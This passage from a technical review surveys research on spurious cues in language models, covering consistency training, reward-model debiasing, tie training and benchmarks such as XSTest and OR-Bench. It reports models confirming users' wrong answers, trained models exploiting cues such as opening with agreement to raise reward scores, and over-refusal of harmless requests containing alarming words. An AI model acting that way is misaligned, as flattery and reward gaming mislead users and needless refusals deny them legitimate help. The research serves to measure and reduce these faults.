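All of these consistency methods need a reference that the cue has not already corrupted. A hint is easy to leave out, but every restaurant review in the earlier example names a dish, so no version is free of the cue. If the model that answers "positive" for pizza and "negative" for sushi is trained to give its answer to the pizza version of each review on the sushi version too, it learns to answer "positive" to everything. Its robustness rate on dish swaps rises to 100%, but its accuracy on balanced reviews stays at 50%. Correct labels would prevent this, and so would filtering out clean prompts that the model answers badly, if the builder can identify them.

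In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested consistency training on models that already had a fault. They made models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The models then also confirmed wrong answers. Activation training increased this sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average, and sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs. Bias-augmented training increased it by 10.0 points, but the increase was not statistically significant.

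They attribute the contrast with Irpan and colleagues to the starting model. Ordinary models usually respond well to a clean prompt, whereas the saved responses of an already sycophantic model may themselves be sycophantic. That is a sound general warning, but it is less clear that it explains this experiment, because the clean prompt in the published example only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion to agree with.

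The effect also depended on the model and the fault. In Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions and left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. When the fault was relying on mentions of ambiance, a spurious cue planted in restaurant reviews, activation training increased it by 9.5 points and bias-augmented training reduced it by 13.2, but neither change was significant. Both methods cut exploitation of flaws in a scoring rule by about 50 points. A builder should therefore measure the fault on clean prompts before and after training.

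### Generated pairs or reweighting

Generating pairs takes more work than reweighting the examples a builder already has, so it needs to bring some advantage. Reweighting gives each example with label y and cue value c the weight

w = P(y)P(c) / P(y, c),

which makes the label and the cue independent in the weighted data. In the set of 1,000 pizza and sushi reviews, each exception gets a weight of 5 and each review that fits the pattern gets 0.56.

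Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, compare theoretical limits on the error of the two approaches. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the error that comes from training on N examples is at most about

- √(d/N) with reweighting
- √(1/N) + D with generated versions of each text

where d measures how strongly the cue and the label depend on each other, and D is the distance between the generated texts and real texts with the same cue. More data reduces the other terms but not D.

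For the reviews, d is 2.78 if we define it as the average squared weight. With 1,000 reviews, generated texts have the lower limit if D is below about 0.021. With 100,000 reviews, D must be below about 0.002. The limits being compared are upper limits, not predictions, but they indicate that generated pairs help most when data are scarce.

They also help most when the cue is strong. The word "never" in MultiNLI is a weak cue, which gives a d of about 1.07 in balanced data. Reweighting 1,000 examples would then leave the equivalent of about 930, compared with 360 for the reviews, so generated text could add little.

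An experiment by Feder and colleagues fits this account. It used 1,755 restaurant reviews, selected so that mentioning food had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating. A language model rewrote each review in the manner of similar reviews that differed in whether they mentioned food. A simple classifier's accuracy was 64% without correction, 68% with reweighting and 75% with the rewritten reviews. When the language model simply wrote more reviews, accuracy fell to 62%, so adding synthetic text without changing the cue did not help.

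Feder and colleagues used a simulation to test how accurate the generated versions need to be. Each artificial example had one set of numbers that depended on the label and another that depended on a cue with eight possible values. A perfect edit moved the second set all the way to its position for a new cue value. The researchers weakened the edits until they moved the second set only a fifth of the way on average. Weaker edits reduced accuracy, especially when the cue and the label were strongly linked, but even the examples generated by these weakened edits beat reweighting when the link was strong. Reweighting became preferable only when the edits were badly corrupted.

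That result is encouraging for edits that remove a cue incompletely, such as a rewrite that leaves a formal review sounding slightly formal. It is weaker evidence about edits in which a language model drops a fact or reverses an opinion, because the weakened edits did not change the numbers that depended on the label. An edit that changes the correct answer puts a wrong label into the training data, so a builder who finds many such edits in an audit has a stronger case for reweighting than the simulation suggests.

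## Training reward models to ignore cues

Like a classifier, a reward model that relies on a spurious cue makes some errors. A model trained on its scores can also learn to produce the cue. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points to any response that opens by agreeing with the user. This changes which of two responses scores higher only if their scores are otherwise within 0.1 points of each other, so an accuracy test may barely detect it. But a model trained on those scores can gain 0.1 points on every response by opening with agreement, whether or not the user is right.

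Reward models can also learn to rely on length and formatting, such as lists and headings, and a slight imbalance in the data is enough to cause this. In open preference datasets, the longer response is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) notes, citing earlier work, that reward models trained on such data learn a strong correlation between length and score.

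### How Crome builds its pairs

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present Crome, which adds generated pairs to ordinary preference data. It works as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. The model rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the "preferred" label.
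3. The pipeline attaches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to unrelated questions and labels each pair as a tie.
4. A reward model trained only on the original data scores the new pairs, and the pipeline keeps those it gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. The final reward model trains on the original pairs and the new ones that remain.

The table shows invented pairs about the Halden Bridge.

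| Question | First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designed the bridge, and when did it open? | "Marta Lind designed it. It opened in 1931." | "Marta Lind designed it. It opened in 1951." | First preferred (accuracy) |
| Who designed the bridge, and when did it open? | "Marta Lind designed it." | "Marta Lind designed it. It opened in 1931." | Second preferred (completeness) |
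| How long should I boil an egg? | "Marta Lind designed it." | "Marta Lind designed it. It opened in 1931." | Tie |

The second pair could train the reward model to favour long answers, because the more complete answer is also longer. The tie counteracts this, since the same extra length earns nothing there. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ), the loss is −log σ(Δ) for a pair with a preferred answer and

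−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

for a tie. The tie loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. If the reward model scores the longer answer 2 points higher, the loss is 1.13, so training reduces the gap.

These ties work better for some cues than for others. An answer keeps its length and formatting when it is paired with a different question. But agreement depends on what the user said, and a question about eggs contains no opinion about the bridge to agree with. The ties could therefore reduce the reward for a phrase like "You're right" without reducing the reward for endorsing a user's mistake. A reward model might also learn to give all irrelevant answers the same score while still favouring longer relevant answers.

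### Crome's results

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM, an earlier method that also adds neutral pairs but does not rewrite answers one quality at a time. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better response, they report that Crome beat RRM by up to 5.4 points on average, 13.18 on safety and 7.19 on reasoning. The gains in their main results for Gemma-2-9B are slightly lower, at 5.30, 12.44 and 7.12 points. Across three base models and two types of reward model, the average gain ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 points. Safety scores improved in all six comparisons, but scores on ordinary chat fell slightly in five.

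They also used reWordBench, which alters the inputs in ways that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. Crome did best on 21 of the 23 kinds of change and raised overall accuracy by up to 9.1%. However, its accuracy fell by 19.8% from RewardBench to reWordBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of its lead on altered inputs seems to come from higher accuracy on the unaltered ones.

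In another kind of tie, a language model rewrote the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one but kept the rejected answer's style, so the two tied on the original question. This version had the largest gain on reWordBench, 12.5%, which fits the concern that ties between irrelevant answers have a limited effect on how the reward model scores relevant ones. The ties with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Training without ties did worse than every version with them.

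### Whether a builder needs a list of cues

Srivastava and colleagues' central claim is that Crome works without a list of spurious cues. The reWordBench results support this, because the training didn't deliberately include any of the changes that reWordBench tests. However, Crome does need a list of good qualities, and a language model may include a spurious cue in that list. If it lists "thoroughness", for example, the new pairs may reward padding. The ties can also cover only cues that vary among the available answers. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the method handles entirely new kinds of cue.

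Checking whether a reward model ignores spurious cues still requires a list of cues to test. A higher benchmark score does not establish that the model ignores length, especially since Ravuru and Srivastava found surface patterns that predicted the preferred response in the related RewardBench2. To test for length, a builder has to compare the model's scores for responses that differ in length but not in quality. For a known cue, making ties directly (pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the cue) also takes less compute. A program can delete emojis from a response with almost no compute, while Crome calls a language model several times for each original pair. Crome's approach is therefore most useful for cues the builder has not identified.

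### Why ties weaken a cue

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse ties in DPO, which needs no separate reward model. They assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, and find two ways for a cue to gain weight. The cue may be more common in preferred responses, or differences in the cue may accompany differences in a real quality, so that some of the quality's weight goes to the cue.

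Suppose a reward model scores responses by length alone. In each training pair, one response is longer by a fixed amount, and the longer one wins 60% of the time. The best-fitting weight gives the longer response log-odds of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Collecting more pairs from the same source does not remove this preference for length, because the longer response still wins 60% of them.

Suppose we add an equal number of ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in length, and pick each winner at random. The longer response now wins 55% of all pairs, and the log-odds fall to 0.20. The ties do not reduce the weight on real qualities, because those do not differ within a tie. The choice must be random, because a model would learn to favour short responses if the shorter one always won.

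More generally, let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ the average squared difference in the cue within those pairs, and s the same quantity within ties. In the simplest case, the ties reduce the cue's weight to at most this fraction of its original value:

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s)

If there are as many ties as ordinary pairs, and the differences in length are the same in both, the fraction is 0.5. If the differences are twice as large in the ties, s is 4λ and the fraction is 0.2. Ties whose responses differ more in the cue therefore lower the fraction more. The formula holds only while differences in score are small.

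Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model that chose between two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as building age and lobby size only correlated with the right choice in training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.25 | 74.00 | 64.20 |
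| With ties | 92.40 | 82.85 | 86.70 |

The ties recovered about half of the loss when the correlation was removed and 80% when it was reversed, without lowering ordinary accuracy. Oddly, the model did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, though any remaining reliance on the correlation should make the reversed test the hardest. The test sets may differ in difficulty, or the ties may have taught the model to rely slightly on the opposite correlation.

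### Choosing and making ties

A tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks ties by how strongly a model trained without them favours one response. On another version of the hotel task, Llama-3.2-1B trained with 500 ties chosen this way was 92.1% accurate when the correlation was reversed, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, the safer of two responses usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones.

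In both tasks, the researchers could change the cue without changing the quality. Ties are harder to build from ordinary preference data, because someone has to judge whether two differently written answers are equally good. Choosing the ties with the largest score gaps could then backfire, since a large gap may mean one answer really is better. Crome's filter has a similar risk, because it keeps the pairs that a first reward model gets wrong, including any with faulty labels. Moya, Matlia and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties for natural data.

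### Changing the representation

Other methods leave the examples unchanged and restrict what information the reward model can use. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes CARD, which splits a text's internal representation into two parts. Training makes one part statistically independent of a named cue, and the reward model receives only that part.

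Ng and colleagues tested CARD by planting the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the training data so that it usually accompanied correct answers, then varying how often it did so in the test. CARD's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for a plain reward model and 54% for one trained with a penalty on dependence on the cue. The reward models were small networks built on BERT. Ng and colleagues also proved that the split is possible without naming a cue if several people label the data and no cue sways them all, but their experiments did not test this.

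*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which splits the reward model's representation into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second predictor learns to predict the preferred response from the other part, and training changes the representation to make that predictor fail. The method does not require a named cue.

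This may not keep cues out of the part that determines the reward. If length predicts preferences in the data, removing predictive information from the other part could push information about length into the reward part. The method also limits how much information the reward part can hold, which may help exclude cues.

CausalRM resisted a planted cue. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in training, then to 30% of both in the test. Compared with training on unaltered data, accuracy fell by 1.7 points for CausalRM and 11.4 for a standard reward model. On mathematics, CausalRM's scores also varied little with length, while the other reward models tended to penalise long answers, so a length cue can work in either direction.

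### Changing the weights

Patterning, the method in *Patterning in Practice*, keeps the same preference pairs but changes how much each one counts. It uses RM-Bench, which presents answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In the Easy part, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the Hard part the wrong one does. For each of 74,508 training pairs, the method estimates how giving the pair more weight would affect the error on each part. It then calculates weights meant to lower the error on Hard and raise it on Easy. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses.

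A Gemma 2 9B reward model's accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy. Overall accuracy barely changed (66.9% to 66.4%), so the method reduced the reliance on style without making the model better at judging these answers. Part of the gain on Hard was to be expected, because the target for the weights came from the same benchmark. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points.

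The weights also lowered accuracy on the Easy part by 44.1 points for safety questions that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. Reducing the reward for length had also reduced the reward for answering. Setting a separate target for each subject raised accuracy on the Hard part by 10.2 points and overall accuracy by 1.7, but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3.

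### Comparing the methods and testing the final model

The main results of these studies do not establish which approach works best, because they do not compare adding examples with changing the representation or weights on the same data and base model. Crome is compared with RRM, which also adds examples, and CausalRM is compared mainly with other reward models that add none. Wang and colleagues compare their 14.2-point gain on Hard with a published 13.2-point gain for SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model, but the SteerRM result comes from a different base model.

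The studies also differ in what they tested:

| Method | Cue named in advance | What the study tested |
|---|---|---|
| Crome | No | Reward model, and its choice among several responses |
| Tie training | Yes, in the experiments | Final model, on choices between two options |
| CARD | Yes, in the experiments | Reward model |
| CausalRM | No | Reward model and final model |
| Patterning | Indirectly, through the benchmark | Reward model |

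Crome's test came close to evaluating a language model trained with each reward model. Each reward model picked the best of up to 32 responses from Gemma-2-9B, and GPT-4 compared the picks. With 32 responses, Crome's pick won 45% of comparisons with RRM's and lost 22%. But this method only selects among responses Gemma-2-9B already gives, while training can move the model towards responses it would rarely have written.

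The mathematics results from Yang, Yang and colleagues show why testing only the reward model is risky. InfoRM, an earlier method that filters the representation, picked the better response in 66.1% of pairs, close to the standard reward model's 67.9%. The language model solved 66.9% of the problems before training. It solved 67.8% after training on the standard reward model's scores, but only 48.0% after training on InfoRM's. During training, InfoRM's predicted rewards moved sharply away from actual accuracy.

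With CausalRM, the final model solved 74.0%, compared with 72.5% for the best rival. In open-ended dialogue, a language model judge rated the CausalRM-trained model's responses better than those of the model trained with the standard reward model in 54.8% of comparisons, and worse in 12.1%. The study's main tests of length and planted phrasing covered only the reward models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the final models relying less on those cues.

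## A worked case: harmless requests refused for alarming words

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process is relying on a spurious cue. The word "kill" is common in requests that a model should refuse, but it doesn't make this one harmful. Researchers call this fault over-refusal and have applied most steps of the pipeline to it.

The correlation comes from safety training, which teaches a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals. If alarming words appear only in those examples, a model can fit the data by refusing whenever it sees such a word. The stock phrases in the refusals also contribute. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates each training response into a refusal statement and the reasons for refusing, and finds that the statement is a significant cause of false refusals.

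Matched pairs provide direct evidence of reliance on alarming words. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) applies a label-flipping edit to 150 harmful requests, generating a harmless counterpart to each that keeps the alarming vocabulary. After standard safety training, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model refused 148 of the harmful requests and 142 of the harmless ones.

### A hand-written test

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe prompts of ten types. Some use a dangerous word in a harmless sense, as in killing time or killing weeds, and others ask about historical events or the private details of fictional characters. They then made minimal edits to these prompts to produce 200 harmful counterparts, such as "kill a person" for "kill a Python process". There are fewer harmful prompts because in four of the types each one is paired with two safe prompts.

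The researchers read every response themselves. The table gives refusals in percent. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the conversation.

| Model | Safe prompts: full refusal | Safe prompts: partial refusal | Harmful prompts: full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 | 97.5 |
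| Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 23.5 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 97.5 |

Mistral 7B scores best on the safe prompts only because it answers almost everything, including most of the harmful prompts. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning oversensitivity to particular words, though they could not check this against the models' training data.

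They also tried scoring the responses automatically by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". This gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2% on the safe prompts, compared with 8.4% when scored by hand. The search relied on a spurious cue too, and in one case it counted a helpful answer about a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer opened with condolences.

### A generated test

Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *OR-Bench*, therefore automated the writing:

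1. A language model writes seed requests that a chatbot ought to refuse, in ten categories such as privacy and violence.
2. The same model rewrites each seed as five harmless requests that still sound alarming. One published result comes from someone who has lost their house keys and needs to get inside. Early rewrites often just moved the request into a film or added the word "legal", so the instructions now rule out both.
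3. Three other language models vote on whether each rewrite is harmless.
4. If they reject one, another model answers it and the moderators judge the answer. If the answer is safe, the request goes into the test after all.

The last step exists because the moderators have the same fault as the models under test. The word "illegal" could lead them to flag a question about which methods of stock trading are illegal.

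The pipeline produced 80,000 harmless prompts. About 1,300 of these, each refused by at least three large models, form a hard set. Another 600 prompts are harmful, but they are not paired with the harmless ones. Claude 3 Opus refused 9.0% of the full set and 91.0% of the hard set, while Llama-3-70b refused 2.2% of the full set and 37.7% of the hard set. Both models were among those used to select the hard set, so their refusal rates on it overstate how often they refuse ordinary requests.

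The choice of test also affects comparisons between models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that several models refused more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench, and warns against generalising from either.

### How wrongly moderated items distort the score

In a trial on 100 prompts, OR-Bench's moderators accepted 96% of the harmless ones and 16% of the harmful ones. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewrites are harmful, 1.8% of the accepted prompts will be. But the published percentages are consistent with a sample containing 25 harmful prompts, and if 25% of the rewrites were harmful, about 5% of the accepted prompts would be.

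Even a 1.8% error rate across 80,000 prompts means 1,440 errors, which is more than the number of prompts in the hard set. Keeping only the prompts that models refuse raises the share of errors, just as keeping only failed pairs does.

Estimates of how many toxic prompts ended up in OR-Bench's hard set differ widely. Two experts labelled the set for Cui and colleagues, and at least one flagged 38 of the 1,319 prompts (2.9%) as toxic. In *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 volunteers to judge a tenth of the set, and the majority considered about half of those prompts toxic. On average, 53% of volunteers called an OR-Bench prompt toxic, compared with 17% for a safe prompt from XSTest.

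The disagreement is partly because the volunteers judged whether a request was toxic, while OR-Bench counts a request as harmless if a safe and helpful answer is possible. A suspicious-sounding question can be toxic by the first standard and harmless by the second. The volunteers were also nearly evenly split on about a third of the prompts, so neither figure is a reliable error rate.

Suppose a share h of the test is really harmful, and a model refuses a share r of the harmless prompts and s of the harmful ones. Its measured over-refusal is

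(1 − h)r + hs.

A perfect model has r = 0 and s = 1, so its score is h. With h at 2.9% the distortion is small, but with h at 50% the perfect model appears to refuse half of all harmless requests. A model that answers everything scores 0% and looks best. Such errors could also account for part of the 0.89 rank correlation that Cui and colleagues found across 32 models between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

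The volunteers judged that Llama-3.1-8B refused about 58% of the sampled OR-Bench prompts, but only 13% of the sample was both refused and harmless in the majority's view. A builder can limit the problem by scoring over-refusal only on prompts that reviewers agree are harmless.

### Training on refusal triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that the harmful requests in safety data also contain harmless material, such as "can you help me" or "create a video", and that safety training links this material to refusal too. They call this harmless material "refusal triggers".

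GPT-4o lists the harmless events in each harmful request, then writes a new request that keeps those events and drops the harm. In one case, the new request is to open an office filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". If GPT-4o refuses to answer the new request, the process starts again.

A Llama 3 model with its safety restrictions removed refused 3.6% of the triggers. After safety training that also included general harmless data, it refused 71.4%. The rate fell to 45.4% when GPT-4o rewrote the triggers to resemble the harmful training requests less closely.

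The remedy is to train the model on the triggers paired with helpful answers, and on the harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue and colleagues compared 248 trigger examples with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The table shows the percentage of requests refused. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and a harmless set in the same format, and SORRY-Bench contains only harmful ones.

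| Model and training | Harmless: JailbreakBench | Harmless: OR-Bench hard set | Harmful: JailbreakBench | Harmful: SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before safety training | 10 | 17 | 20 | 14 |
| Fine-tuned, general examples | 96 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Fine-tuned, trigger examples | 56 | 59 | 97 | 92 |
| Reinforcement learning, general examples | 67 | 98 | 100 | 92 |
| Reinforcement learning, trigger examples | 18 | 57 | 95 | 75 |
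| Qwen2.5, before safety training | 6 | 10 | 22 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned, general examples | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned, trigger examples | 75 | 52 | 99 | 95 |

The trigger examples reduced refusals of harmless requests in every comparison, but safety declined somewhat. The decline was largest with reinforcement learning, where refusals on SORRY-Bench fell from 92% to 75%. In Xue and colleagues' results for Llama 3, over-refusal on JailbreakBench rose from 10% to 56% after fine-tuning on triggers, although they write that this fine-tuning brought over-refusal below its original level.

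The general examples make a weak comparison, because the Llama 3 model fine-tuned with them refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, which suggests it had learned to refuse almost anything. When fine-tuned with trigger examples, the model refused 1%. The researchers explain the gains on mathematics and database tasks by pointing to words such as "drop" and "execute", which sound dangerous in one setting and are routine in another. This may explain the gains on database tasks, but it can't explain refusals of school arithmetic.

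The added examples helped more when they were close to the safety data. With looser rewrites of the triggers, refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%. All of these rates come from searching for refusal phrases, which misclassified the answer about the hamster.

### Separating the two kinds of prompt before safety training

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, generate no new prompts. They ask why training a model to refuse one request x makes it refuse another request x′. For a small training step, the change in the probability of refusal is roughly

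ΔP(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

where K measures how similarly the two requests act on the model's weights during training. They found that K between harmful and merely alarming prompts was high and stayed high throughout safety training, so refusals spread from one group to the other.

Their method, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before ordinary safety training. This stage uses the 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones from another dataset. It trains the model to pull together its middle-layer representations of prompts from the same group and push apart those from different groups.

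Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71% of OR-Bench's hard set, compared with 34% after ordinary safety training. Putting the same 250 prompts directly into the safety data gave 53%, so the extra stage achieved more than the examples alone. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts barely changed, from 95% to 94%. Llama-3-8B went from answering 59% of the hard set to 85%, while its share of safe responses fell from 93% to 91%. On ordinary requests, a judge model preferred the refined models' answers in only 46% of comparisons, so there was some loss of quality.

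The two groups of prompts differ in origin as well as in harm, so a model could separate them by recognising XSTest's short, carefully written questions. An audit with surface features should look for this kind of artefact. XSTest's own harmful prompts would have made a better second group because they share the style of the safe ones.

### Choosing and rewriting prompts with several agents

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, built a training set of 2,400 examples, half harmful and half harmless. To choose varied prompts, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to one recognisable subject. They scored each feature by dividing the odds that a safety prompt activates it by the odds that a general prompt does, then taking the logarithm of this ratio.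 A feature active in 20% of safety prompts and 2% of general ones scores 2.5. Features with positive scores count as related to safety, and a program repeatedly picks the prompt that adds the most new safety-related features per word.

The 1,200 harmless prompts chosen this way come from OR-Bench, and a group of agents makes them harder. A generator rewrites each prompt to sound more alarming, for example by asking how to clean up a spilled drink in a bar without anyone noticing. A guard model then checks whether the new version looks unsafe. If the guard model flags it, a judge decides whether it is actually harmful. The generator revises any prompt that is harmful or too plainly innocent. A final agent writes an answer that helps with the harmless part and warns about any risk.

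A professional annotator reviewed 200 of the finished prompts and accepted 91% as harmless but likely to be refused. The generator and the judge were the same model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, so they may make the same mistakes.

The researchers trained a Llama 3.1 model that had no earlier safety training. The table gives averages over their benchmarks, in percent.

| Training data | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe responses to harmful requests |
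|---|---|---|
| Harmful half only | 56.5 | 2.1 |
| Harmless half only | 18.1 | 27.4 |
| Both halves | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| WildJailbreak, 262,000 examples of both kinds | 28.5 | 10.8 |

The first two runs used 2,400 examples each, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. The small set beat WildJailbreak on safety and matched it on refusals on average, with XSTest as the one large exception. On that test, the model trained on the small set refused 34.8% of safe prompts, while the one trained on WildJailbreak refused 6.4%.

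The choice of features seems to matter. When a language model labelled the safety features instead, refusals of harmless requests rose from 27.7% to 39.1%. But no run put randomly chosen prompts through the same agents, so it is unknown how much feature-guided selection helps.

### Understanding or a new shortcut

A model trained on harmless requests that contain alarming words may learn to judge what the user wants, or may learn a second shortcut, such as complying whenever an alarming word appears in a technical setting. The table compares the two shortcuts with the right response.

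| Request | Right response | Refuse alarming words | Refuse them except in technical settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a Python process | Answer | Refuse | Answer |
| How to kill time at an airport | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| How to kill a person | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| How to kill processes on someone else's server to cause damage | Refuse | Refuse | Answer |
| The same damaging request, with "stop" for "kill" | Refuse | Answer | Answer |

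XSTest's pair about the Python process and the person cannot expose the new shortcut, because the edit changes both the setting and the harm, so a model that follows the shortcut handles both requests correctly. The test needs a harmful counterpart that keeps the alarming word and the technical setting and changes only the purpose, the target or the user's permission. Rewording that harmful request in milder language then tests whether the refusal depends on the alarming word. A pair should count as a success only if the model answers the harmless request and refuses the harmful one.

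The same applies to any other feature the training examples share. If many trigger examples contain "legally", as the one about the filing cabinet does, the test should include harmful requests that contain it too. The pairs in *DeShortcut-Align* keep the vocabulary but change the purpose to education, defence or auditing, so a model could pass by accepting any request framed that way.

None of the three training studies reports a test with this control:

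| Method | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal triggers | OR-Bench, JailbreakBench, and ordinary chat, mathematics and database tasks | JailbreakBench, SORRY-Bench, HEx-PHI | Same format on JailbreakBench, but wording and setting not held fixed |
| Contrastive refinement | XSTest, CoCoNot, OR-Bench, OKTest, PHTest | I-Malicious, I-CoNa, I-Controversial, HarmfulQ, AdvBench | XSTest's, used only to track training |
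| Feature-guided synthesis | XSTest, FalseReject, EvoRefuse, PHTest, OKTest | HarmEval, S-Eval, SALAD-Bench, Jailbreak-Distillation | None |

Lu and colleagues tracked their smallest model's responses to both halves of XSTest during training, and it learned to refuse the harmful prompts while still answering most of the safe ones. But the safe prompts had been in its training data, so this does not show that it could tell safe prompts from harmful ones in new pairs.

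Jailbreak prompts, which put harmful requests in innocent-looking settings, come closest to testing the new shortcut. On S-Eval's jailbreak prompts, a Qwen3.5 model that Li and colleagues trained on both halves of their data gave unsafe responses 26.2% of the time, compared with 13.4% for one trained on 2,400 harmful prompts alone. Relying on the setting to judge a request would have this effect. However, unsafe responses to plainly worded harmful requests also rose, from 3.9% to 16.3%, which suggests that the model trained on both halves was more willing to comply in general. That model had also seen only half as many harmful examples.

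## Whether training carries over to other cues

A model that has learned to disregard a professor's hint will encounter cases that its training didn't cover. The hint may be worded differently, or it may come after the answer options instead of before the question. The prompt may contain another kind of cue, such as worked examples with wrong answers. The professor may also be right, in which case a model that ignores hints loses useful information. A builder has to test these four cases separately, because a model can pass one and fail the others.

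Test data described as "held-out" may contain new questions but familiar cues. In Gautam and colleagues' study of attention training, a hint raised Llama's rate of choosing the hinted answer on held-out data by 18.3 points before training and by only 0.5 points afterwards. Gupta and colleagues found from the published code that the questions were new but the wordings of the hints came from the training data. When they trained Llama on differently worded hints, the hints in the same test raised the rate by 6.2 points.

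### A benchmark with 124 cues

The best evidence for transfer to new kinds of cue comes from models that read both images and text. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built the SpuriVerse benchmark from a model's errors:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then went through its errors and proposed visual features that might have misled it, which left 1,717 candidates. Two of the researchers reviewed these and accepted 194.
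3. For each one, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without. If the question is about the weather and the answer is "sunny", one scene might include a person holding an umbrella.
4. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene, 3,880 in all, for about $310. People checked that the pictures matched the descriptions.
5. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the feature. This left 124 questions, each with its own cue.

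Each cue in SpuriVerse comes with one real image, which GPT-4o got wrong, and ten synthetic images that contain the cue.

The 30-point rule is a loose filter because 30 points is only three pictures out of ten. If a feature had no effect and a model had a 50% chance of getting each picture right, a gap that large would still appear about 13% of the time. With three such models, at least one would show it about 35% of the time. Real models answer similar pictures more consistently, so fewer faulty items probably passed than these figures suggest.

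All 15 models tested did worse on the real images than guessing, which scores 40.7%. The best model scored 37.9%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose only images that GPT-4o had already answered wrongly. GPT-4o scored 15.3% when it answered them again.

For the training experiment, the researchers put 70% of the cues in the training set, 10% in a validation set and 20% in the test set. They repeated this with five different splits. The table gives accuracy in percent on real images with unseen cues and on ordinary images from the same sources.

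| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-11B: unseen cues | Ordinary images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: unseen cues | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary images | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Real images with cues | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Synthetic images with cues | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Synthetic and ordinary images | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

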